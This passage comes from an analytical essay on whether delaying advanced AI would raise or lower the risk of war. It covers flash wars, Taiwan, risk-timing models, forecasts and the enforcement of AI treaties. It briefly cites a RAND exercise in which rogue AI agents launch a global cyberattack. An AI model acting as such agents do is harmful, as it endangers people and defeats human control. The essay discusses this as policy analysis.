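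Fearon notes that this could sometimes favour peace. A general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated the army's computers is less confident that a complicated attack will work. This restraint disappears if one side is sure that only the other side's computers have been penetrated.

A separate danger is that automated military systems could escalate a conflict faster than leaders can follow. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe out about 9 percent of the value of American shares within minutes, though most of it came back almost as quickly. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes a possible military equivalent, a "flash war", in which one side's automated system reacts to an apparent attack, the other side's system reacts to that, and heavy fighting is under way before any leader understands what has happened. Missile strikes could not be undone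 the way a stock exchange can cancel bad trades the next day.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold to such a rule, particularly a weaker state that feared losing its forces in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help it retaliate even if its leaders had been killed. Under the agreement, a human who makes the final decision could still rely on an AI system for the warning, the identity of the attacker and the list of possible responses.

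War games provide a little evidence about such crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries and found that all five models tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date, and their behaviour depended on the scenarios the researchers wrote.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Day After AGI, a series of RAND exercises in which human players discuss an AI crisis with someone playing the national security adviser. In one scenario, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. According to RAND's report on that exercise, the players needed above all to find out who was responsible. If they had blamed China for an attack that no government ordered, they could have started a war by mistake. All the players took the part of American officials, so the exercise shows how one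 government might deliberate, but it can't measure how often two governments would end up fighting.

### Taiwan

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan without either bombing the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war, because the island produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. China could cut off that supply by attacking or blockading Taiwan, while presenting the war as a matter of sovereignty.

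As the United States and its partners build chip factories elsewhere, a war over Taiwan would do less harm to American AI each year. A Chinese government that wanted to use such a war to slow American progress might therefore attack sooner rather than wait, as Japan did in 1941 when its oil reserves were shrinking.

But American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so attacking Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a superintelligence that was six months away, though it would do more to slow a rival over five or ten years. An attack would also carry the usual risks of a difficult invasion and possible war with the United States. AI is therefore more likely to add to China's existing reasons for attacking Taiwan than to be the main reason.

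AI could also affect whether China expected to succeed. Fearon warns that if China were first to use AGI to improve its targeting, it might be able to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Fearon thinks the United States could make them much safer by hiding and dispersing them, as nuclear powers do with their weapons. Fearon also expects AI to favour defenders in general, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground or water.

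### Whether faster development would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps challenges the idea that speed is the problem. She argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when everyone knows that something powerful is coming but nobody knows how close a rival is. Governments that can't tell whether a new system is defensive or offensive tend to assume the worst. From 1945 to 1962, this kind of uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner and in plain view, the uncertain period would be shorter. AGI might then help governments simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

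Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion in the same volume. Competition leads companies to spend less time testing their systems, and the strategic situation could change within weeks. The Cold War became more stable only after years of work on doctrine, diplomacy and military contacts. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened their leaders. A fast race would leave little time to do similar work on AI.

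They disagree partly because they expect different timelines for advanced AI. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertain period could be very long. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be much shorter, so there is less of it to cut.

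Kreps is concerned with wars caused by private information, which openness can reduce. Preventive war comes from a commitment problem instead, and openness can make it more likely, because a state that can see how far behind it is falling knows when to attack. Delaney accepts this drawback but thinks transparency would probably reduce the risk overall.

The Cold War provides an example of each effect. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, which calmed American fears of a "missile gap". The United States then publicly announced its superiority. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year, to make up for a weakness he could no longer hide.

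Kreps's argument also works only if governments can observe the race, such as through published tests or records of how much computing power each developer uses. She acknowledges that China might prefer secrecy, as might an American government that feared theft. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that she and Brundage describe. In the preventive-war model, speed is harmful when the same shift in power happens in fewer years. A fall of 10 points in one year led to war, while the same fall over two years did not. Faster development is therefore safer only if it removes a lot of uncertainty without making the shift much more abrupt. That could happen if several countries reached each new level of AI at about the same time.

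*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produces, rather than win the race at all costs or slow it. An attacker would then gain less from striking American data centres, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second. In the model, good defences raise *p*₂, the weaker state's later chance of winning, which reduces its reason to attack now. China could adopt the same strategy. But fortified data centres are also harder to inspect or sabotage, so a rival considering an attack might strike before the fortifications were finished.

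## How delay changes the time spent exposed to war

Delaying advanced AI may reduce the danger of a war over AI, but the other causes of war remain. The world would spend more years exposed to its present rivalries and nuclear weapons, without whatever help advanced AI might give in keeping the peace.

### Background risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these two dangers "state risk" and "step risk". State risk is the background risk that builds up for as long as the world stays as it is, and step risk is the transition risk that comes from the change itself. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or postpone it.

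Existing nuclear arsenals pose a background risk that accumulates each year. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, the total is about 5 percent over ten years and 22 percent over fifty. The risk of a war over AI is closer to one that the world runs once. Waiting reduces that risk only if people use the time well, for example by protecting nuclear forces against new weapons or agreeing on how to share the gains from AI.

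### The break-even rule

Let *h*₀ be the yearly risk of catastrophic war before advanced AI and *h*₁ the yearly risk afterwards. Let *r*₀ be the transition risk if nobody delays, and *r*₁ the transition risk after a delay of *D* years. As long as these risks are small, one can simply add them up. Over the next *T* years, the total risk without a delay is about *r*₀ + *h*₁*T*. With a delay, it is about *h*₀*D* + *r*₁ + *h*₁(*T* − *D*). Delay therefore lowers the total risk of war if

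*r*₀ − *r*₁ > (*h*₀ − *h*₁) × *D*

Suppose that the yearly risk is 0.5 percent now and would be 0.1 percent with advanced AI. A ten-year delay then has to cut transition risk by more than 4 percentage points. A cut from 10 percent to 5 would be enough. If transition risk is only 3 percent to begin with, no ten-year delay can pass the test, because it can't remove more risk than there is. (Adding risks slightly overstates the total. An exact calculation that starts from 10 percent requires a cut of 3.7 points.)

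If *h*₁ is at least as high as *h*₀, delay does not increase the risk of war by changing the time spent exposed to it. If *h*₁ is strictly higher, delay reduces the total risk even if the transition remains as dangerous as before.

The rule treats all catastrophic wars as equally bad. If a war during the transition would kill ten times as many people as an ordinary nuclear war, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough to justify the same ten-year delay.

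### The yearly chance of a catastrophic war

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk, published as *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of prediction, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and a sample of the American public 10 percent. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these forecasts come to roughly 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year.

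Such figures are imprecise. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a yearly chance of between 0.05 and 0.06 percent that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is no lower than the 2024 figure for 10 million deaths, although the smaller catastrophe should be more likely. Estimates also depend on how forecasters define the event. In 2005, 79 experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent, or 2.2 percent a year, but that included attacks with a single bomb.

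The 2024 survey also left out great-power wars without nuclear weapons, so its figures are too low as estimates of *h*₀. But some participants worried about new military technology. If they were thinking of AI, their forecasts already include some transition risk, which the rule would count twice.

The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Together, these answers imply that about half of the 5 percent risk comes from futures where China invades, since a 25 percent chance of a 10 percent risk contributes 2.5 points. Medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly, and participants spread the risk fairly evenly over five regional rivalries. Still, much of *h*₀ seems to come from a dispute over sovereignty, which material abundance would do little to settle.

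The historical record suggests a higher figure than the experts gave. Two wars between great powers have killed more than 10 million people since 1815, a rate of about 1 percent a year. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that trade, democracy, international institutions and changing attitudes have made such wars rarer. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study extreme risks, replied that a few enormous wars account for most deaths and that long gaps between them are normal. When they scale past deaths to today's population, wars that kill more than 10 million people are on average over a century apart. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no steady decline in how often states used force before the Cold War ended, and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large.

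The length of the peace since 1945 can't settle the argument. If the yearly risk had been 1 percent throughout, the chance of getting through 81 years without such a war would have been 44 percent. At 0.25 percent, it would have been 82 percent. The long peace therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, and Pinker's case depends mostly on whether the causes he identifies are real and will last.

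The table shows how many percentage points a ten-year delay would have to cut from transition risk, depending on *h*₀ and on how much of *h*₀ advanced AI would remove.

| Yearly risk before advanced AI | Basis | AI removes four fifths of it | AI removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Superforecasters | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.25% | Experts | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | American public | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1% | Great-power wars since 1815 | 8 | 1 |

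The scarcity argument supports roughly the figures in the last column if plenty prevents only wars for wealth, which are about one in twelve wars by Lebow's count. People who blame the Second World War on fear of scarcity would choose a larger share. Even so, plenty alone is unlikely to justify the figures in the third column, which require advanced AI to help keep the peace in other ways.

Governments can also lower *h*₀ without advanced AI. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The two most popular were a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states and reviews of how each state might use its weapons by accident. If the six policies cut *h*₀ from 0.25 to 0.125 percent and *h*₁ stayed at 0.05 percent, the added risk from a ten-year delay would fall from 2 percentage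 points to 0.75. But the experts gave each of the two most popular policies only a 15 percent chance of adoption.

### How AI could help keep the peace without plenty

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could advise leaders on the consequences of major decisions, help governments coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. None of these benefits requires cheap goods, so *h*₁ could be low even if the scarcity argument is wrong.

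Leaders would benefit from better advice. When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, they put its chance of success at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". Williams and colleagues report that Kennedy apparently took this to mean the odds were good. An AI adviser could give the probability as a number, explain the reasoning and show how accurate its earlier forecasts had been.

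Better forecasts would still leave some disagreements, though. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes the American debate during the Cuban missile crisis. The hawks wanted whatever was most likely to force the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep the risk of nuclear war as low as possible. The two sides could have agreed on every probability and still chosen differently. A government could also use an excellent adviser to find a better way to win a war.

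AI could make treaties easier to monitor by examining far more satellite images, shipping records and sensor data than human inspectors can. In the earlier example of a thousandfold expansion, a country that sees a 10 percent chance of its rival breaking an agreement should accept up to a 15 percent risk of ruin to seize most of the resources. If monitoring reduced the chance of a broken agreement to 1 percent, the acceptable risk would fall to about 7 percent. With the utility function −1/*c*, where extra resources lose their value faster, the acceptable risk would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. Any improvement in monitoring would depend largely on whether AI helped inspectors more than it helped people hide violations.

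The greatest benefit might come from binding commitments, because preventive war results from a promise that nobody can enforce. Two states could examine an AI system and then let it carry out a treaty automatically. It might release payments on schedule or shut down a data centre that exceeded the agreed limits. This would address the commitment problem more directly than cheap energy would. Each side would have to be sure that the other couldn't tamper with the system and that the system was safe.

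States could bind themselves to threats in the same way. Suppose China's system will launch an invasion if Taiwan declares independence, and an American system will respond with missile strikes. Each threat might deter the other side for years, but one false report could start a war that neither government could call off.

Advanced AI could also raise *h*₁ by helping more countries, or even small groups, make very destructive weapons. If each new generation of AI gives one side another sudden advantage, the transition may never really end, and the danger of preventive war will return every few years. AI might also make missile submarines easier to detect, but when participants in the nuclear survey imagined that change, their median forecast of catastrophe stayed the same.

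Low risk after the transition may also come with high risk during it. A state too powerful for anyone to resist might prevent all further great-power wars, which would bring *h*₁ close to zero. But its rivals might attack first to avoid living under it. An agreement between several strong states could avoid that problem, though it would be harder to maintain.

Some of these benefits don't need advanced AI. Existing systems can search satellite images and analyse draft agreements. If governments used them during a delay, *h*₀ would fall and waiting would add less risk of war.

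### How long to wait

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model for finding the best length of delay. As Bostrom summarizes it, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety equals the background risk. Binder's model deals with risks to humanity's survival, but the same method works for war.

Suppose transition risk falls by 10 percent of its current value each year. While it is high, another year of waiting removes a lot of risk. As it gets lower, each year removes less, until the gain no longer makes up for another year of background risk. The best moment to stop is when transition risk has fallen to

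*r** = (*h*₀ − *h*₁) / (*h*₀ − *h*₁ + *k*)

where *k* is the rate of decline, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year. The four rows below use the same values of *h*₀ as the previous table and assume that advanced AI removes four fifths of the background risk.

| Background risk that AI would remove each year | Stop waiting when transition risk reaches | Best wait if it starts at 2% | Best wait if it starts at 10% |
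|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 points | 0.4% | 16 years | 31 years |
| 0.2 points | 1.9% | 8 months | 16 years |
| 0.4 points | 3.7% | none | 10 years |
| 0.8 points | 7.1% | none | 3 years |

Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive attack over AI unlikely. If that means transition risk is only about 2 percent, the nuclear experts' estimate of background risk gives little reason to delay AI to avoid war. The superforecasters' lower estimate could still justify waiting 16 years.

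The weakest assumption is the steady 10 percent decline in transition risk. AI safety researchers may well learn something every year, but rival governments don't necessarily come to trust each other more. The Cuban missile crisis came seventeen years after the first atomic bomb, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union were much more heavily armed. If advanced AI would lower the yearly risk of war, waiting can't help if transition risk stays the same, and is even worse if transition risk rises.

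Governments may also disagree about when to stop delaying. A country that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction, and expects AI to remove that danger, should stop waiting once transition risk falls to about 9 percent. For the world as a whole, the right level might be 2 percent. A threatened country could therefore reasonably go ahead when everyone else would be safer if it waited.

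The answer also depends on whether one counts all catastrophic wars or only threats to humanity's survival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that each year of delay would cut the existential risk from AI by about 1 percentage point. It puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 points a year, so delay looks clearly better if only existential risk counts. The experts' forecast for a nuclear war that kills 10 million people is about 250 times as high, or roughly 0.25 points a year. The estimated 1-point reduction comes from research on controlling AI, so it doesn't show that delay would make a war between states less likely.

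### Whether faster growth leads to safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a broader argument for speed in *Existential risk and growth* (2020), before he urged the United States to race for superintelligence. He suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this. On this view, risk rises with growth at first, then falls as people get richer and spend a larger share of their income on safety.

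In the model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*, where *C* is total consumption and *H* is total spending on safety. The exponents *ε* and *β* measure how strongly consumption and safety spending affect risk. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, illustrates the model with *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3. With these values, risk rises by about 7 percent if consumption and safety spending both double. To keep risk constant while consumption doubles, people have to spend about two and a half times as much on safety. If *ε* is much larger than *β*, no amount of spending can prevent an eventual catastrophe, and Aschenbrenner considers this surprisingly possible.

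The draft sets today's risk of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year and simulates thirty years of faster growth. This raises the long-run chance of survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, although risk is higher for hundreds of years first. If growth stopped, risk would stay at its current level until a catastrophe happened. But a temporary slowdown slightly improves the chance of survival if growth catches up afterwards. In this model, then, a pause is harmful if it leaves the world permanently poorer than it would have been, but may not be if growth catches up quickly.

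The results also depend on the whole world choosing its safety spending sensibly, which is a serious problem when the danger is war. The researcher Carl Shulman makes this objection in a comment quoted in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's forum post (leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*). He points out that if humanity decided collectively how much to spend on nuclear war, it would spend nothing and there would be no arsenals. States arm because they fear one another, and they can keep doing so however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also acknowledges that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected fall in risk.

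Shulman's objection means that this model cannot show that growth prevents war. A rich country may value its citizens' lives more and still spend its money on weapons because its rival is doing the same. Anyone who argues that growth prevents war then has to explain how wealth would solve the bargaining problems Fearon describes.

In the same discussion, another reader doubted that risk would stay high if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The economist Philip Trammell, who supervised Aschenbrenner's work, answered that most current risk probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. As an illustration, halting growth might lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent per century. This part of the argument applies well to war, because a moratorium on AI would not remove existing missiles.

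Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if danger comes only from the current level of technology, faster progress can't increase the total risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. A yearly risk of 0.25 percent, for example, adds up to about 5 percent over twenty years and about 2.5 percent over ten.

They find no general answer once progress itself is risky and the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed halves the length of the transition. If *ζ* is 1, the yearly risk doubles and the total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total risk doubles. The earlier model of preventive war, in which a fast loss of power led to war but a slower one did not, behaves like an extreme case of high *ζ*.

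An AI delay also differs from a general slowdown because missile and weapons research might continue during it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) limit their claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. Delaying only AI would be worse than a general slowdown if AI would mostly have helped governments detect attacks and enforce treaties, but better if it would mostly have helped them attack.

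### Bostrom's case for short delays

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom usually recommends launching superintelligence at once or within a few years. His simplest calculation compares the 40 more years the average person can expect to live today with the 1,400 years that might be possible if superintelligence ended ageing and most disease. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below 97 percent.

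War has almost no effect on this result. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year. A 0.25 percent yearly chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity would add only 0.025 percentage points, a hundredth of that rate. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people already die every year, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

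Bostrom then allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 5 percent, he recommends launching immediately. If the same figures instead describe transition risk, and the only harm from waiting is a background war risk of 0.2 percentage points a year, the best wait is about 22 years from a starting risk of 20 percent and about 9 years from 5 percent.

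In one of Bostrom's own variations, the death rate before launch falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds, so people lose similarly little by waiting. Most of the recommended pauses get only slightly longer, partly because Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses fastest soon after AGI becomes available, and partly because he gives less weight to later benefits. With a lower discount rate, some of the pauses become much longer. A person who wants a better life soon may therefore still prefer a short delay, for reasons unrelated to preventing war.

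Critics also object to the rest of Bostrom's calculation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that it leaves out future generations and ignores consent. He thinks most people would refuse anything like a 20 percent risk of extinction in return for a very long life, and that a solid majority of humanity should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people alive today and that other factors would matter to an overall decision, but Häggström worries that policymakers will take the results as advice anyway.

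The model also measures outcomes in expected years of life, so a 1 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 1 percent of people. Someone who thinks a war is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, because it also destroys cities and governments, would weigh background risk more heavily than Bostrom does. That would strengthen the case for speed if advanced AI made war less likely, and weaken it if the race to build AI were the greater danger.

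Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers could learn much more about safety from the real system than from its predecessors. For preventing war, this may be the worst time to pause, since rivals would know that the leader was close to a large advantage and would have a last chance to act. Bostrom acknowledges that systems close to AGI could raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war, and he recommends shorter pauses if the world becomes more dangerous then. If the yearly risk of war rose from 0.25 to 2 percent during the pause, pausing for one year would bring about as much risk of war as waiting eight years at today's level.

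## How a pause or ban could itself raise or lower the risk

How governments delay advanced AI may affect the risk of war as much as how long the delay lasts. For example, a treaty and a campaign of sabotage could each postpone advanced AI by five years, but they would not carry the same risk of war.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, several of which involve relations between states. Campaigning for a pause could intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. If superintelligence could overpower humanity, a government may conclude that whoever controlled it could overpower everyone else. American leaders don't yet seem to favour restraint. Rendall and colleagues cite a report that in September 2026 President Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown.

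A pause that exempts national security could move research into military laboratories, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses and less openness. Rivals would then know less about the technology and have more reason to fear it. The risk of war could therefore rise even if AI advanced more slowly.

An international agreement could also lead to conflict if one country accuses another of cheating. Past accusations have more often ended treaties than started wars. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, but no war followed when defectors exposed it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles, and withdrew five years later. But a secret superintelligence project would probably alarm a rival much more than a few banned missiles.

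### Whether a pause would feel like a slump

Bostrom's worry that a recession would encourage zero-sum thinking has some support. The economists Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 20,000 Americans and found less zero-sum thinking among people whose families had moved up economically over generations. International survey data also showed less of it among people who grew up when the economy was expanding faster.

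These findings concern slow changes in attitudes, and the researchers didn't test whether zero-sum thinking leads to war. If growth matters most during childhood and youth, a five-year pause would mainly affect the attitudes of people too young to govern. The leaders deciding on war during the pause would have formed their views decades earlier.

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make societies more tolerant and democratic, while stagnation makes them less so. He treats the United States in the 1930s as an important exception, because the Depression led to the New Deal.

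The Depression affected the risk of war largely through the leaders it brought to power. It helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany. In Japan, it ruined many silk farmers, which strengthened the militarists whose allies in the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Britain, France and the United States also suffered, but they became more anxious to avoid war. Japan and Germany had recovered economically before they started their larger wars in 1937 and 1939. The 2008 financial crisis caused the worst global slump since the Depression, and no great-power war followed.

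Forgoing future gains from AI is also quite different from a recession, in which people lose jobs and income they already have. In a pause, they would keep what they have and miss only improvements they have never experienced. Friedman thinks people judge their living standards partly by comparison with their own past, so most might hardly notice the loss. A pause of several decades could be different if other sources of growth also weakened.

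A sudden ban could still cause an ordinary recession by stopping investment. The five largest technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, equal to more than 1 percent of American GDP, although they spent some of it abroad. If most of that spending stopped and share prices collapsed, many people outside the industry would suffer. Governments could reduce the shock by phasing in the ban and letting companies keep selling existing AI services.

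### Enforcing a ban by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. His position follows from his premises, since many people would probably survive a nuclear war. The argument is much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be safe.

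The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

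If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a violator, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft calls these measures Protective Actions, forbids members to use them for conquest or regime change, and requires members to explain publicly what would make them stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could also attack countries that never joined, and any that left and then tried to build superintelligence.

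The obvious objection is that this could start a war. A country outside the treaty has made no promise to accept an attack, and a member might break its promise once attacked. The coalition's council would review whether an attack was justified, but possibly only afterwards. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would consider force anyway, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. An American think tank has already discussed striking Chinese data centres even though no treaty exists, which supports the first claim. But the threat is far more credible against a small country than against the United States or China.

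The draft treaty's inspection rules add to the risk of war. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to trust it, leave the treaty or consider an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

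### What happened when states used force

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not start a war with Israel, but Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret nuclear programme. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions, but its aftermath is discouraging. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years, which left Western intelligence agencies with much less reliable information. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned. Inspectors had returned a few months earlier and found no active nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed well over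 100,000 people.

Iran answered the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors. The attacks didn't settle the conflict, and the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran in February 2026.

Force has sometimes delayed a weapons programme without starting a major war, but it has also tended to drive out inspectors or push the work into secrecy. An AI ban meant to last decades would need continued inspections.

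Even a small chance of escalation would matter. If a treaty had a 5 percent chance of leading to an attack on a suspected violator, and one in five such attacks grew into a catastrophic war, the treaty would add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophic war. That equals four years of background risk at the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.25 percent a year.

### Limits that rivals accepted

Rivals have also agreed to restrain themselves without threatening to attack violators. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 and largely stopped building battleships for ten years. Battleships were hard to hide, so cheating on numbers was difficult. The navies instead competed in building cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

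Japanese nationalists resented their country's lower rank under the Washington Naval Treaty, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936, five years before Japan attacked the United States. The treaty saved money and calmed a naval race for over a decade, but it did not settle who would dominate East Asia.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted since 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They allowed underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty worked because it banned what each side could detect from a distance, but it left them free to keep developing weapons through underground tests.

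An AI treaty on the same principle might limit the size of data centres and leave alone what runs inside them.

### Inspection and secrecy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors would help the United States choose targets. Saddam Hussein also told American interrogators after his capture that he had worried about looking weak to Iran. If he was telling the truth, proving that he had no forbidden weapons might have prevented war with the United States but made war with Iran seem more likely.

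AI makes the trade-off worse. An inspector who learns how a data centre works may also learn how to sabotage it, and the centre's computers may hold commercial and military secrets. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards would make military AI recognisable, for example through different hardware. That could help limit weapons, but a pause also has to stop civilian companies from training more powerful general models.

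Some checks would reveal relatively little secret information. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore check that a data centre had only slow cables, without reading its data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI system could inspect a project and, without disclosing its code, confirm that it obeyed the agreed limits, though both sides would first have to trust that system.

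*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main treaty proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) break enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: stopping anyone from acquiring uncontrolled computing power, finding any that already exists, and keeping monitored computers from escaping control. All three become harder as AI needs less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years.

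For this reason, they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that some research, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers, would also weaken inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But a small team with ordinary computers and a new idea would be much harder to find.

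*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests making secrecy harder before any pause begins, perhaps by tracking all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or submarines. These measures would help each government check for hidden projects but would leave data centres more exposed to attack.

### When both states prefer restraint

Whether an agreement can last without force depends on what each country would gain by breaking it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, present a RAND model in which two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. They have equal chances if they move at the same pace, but a careful country has only a chance *x* of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger, which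 can include great-power conflict. When one country is careful, the other gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 12. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is 15, they are in a trust dilemma instead. Each will still accelerate if it expects its rival to, because it will then bear *c* whether or not it accelerates.

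The researchers also let the countries collect smaller benefits from AI in each round until AGI arrives. If *c* is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint can last if careful development brings at least 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone. If that chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 2. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant.

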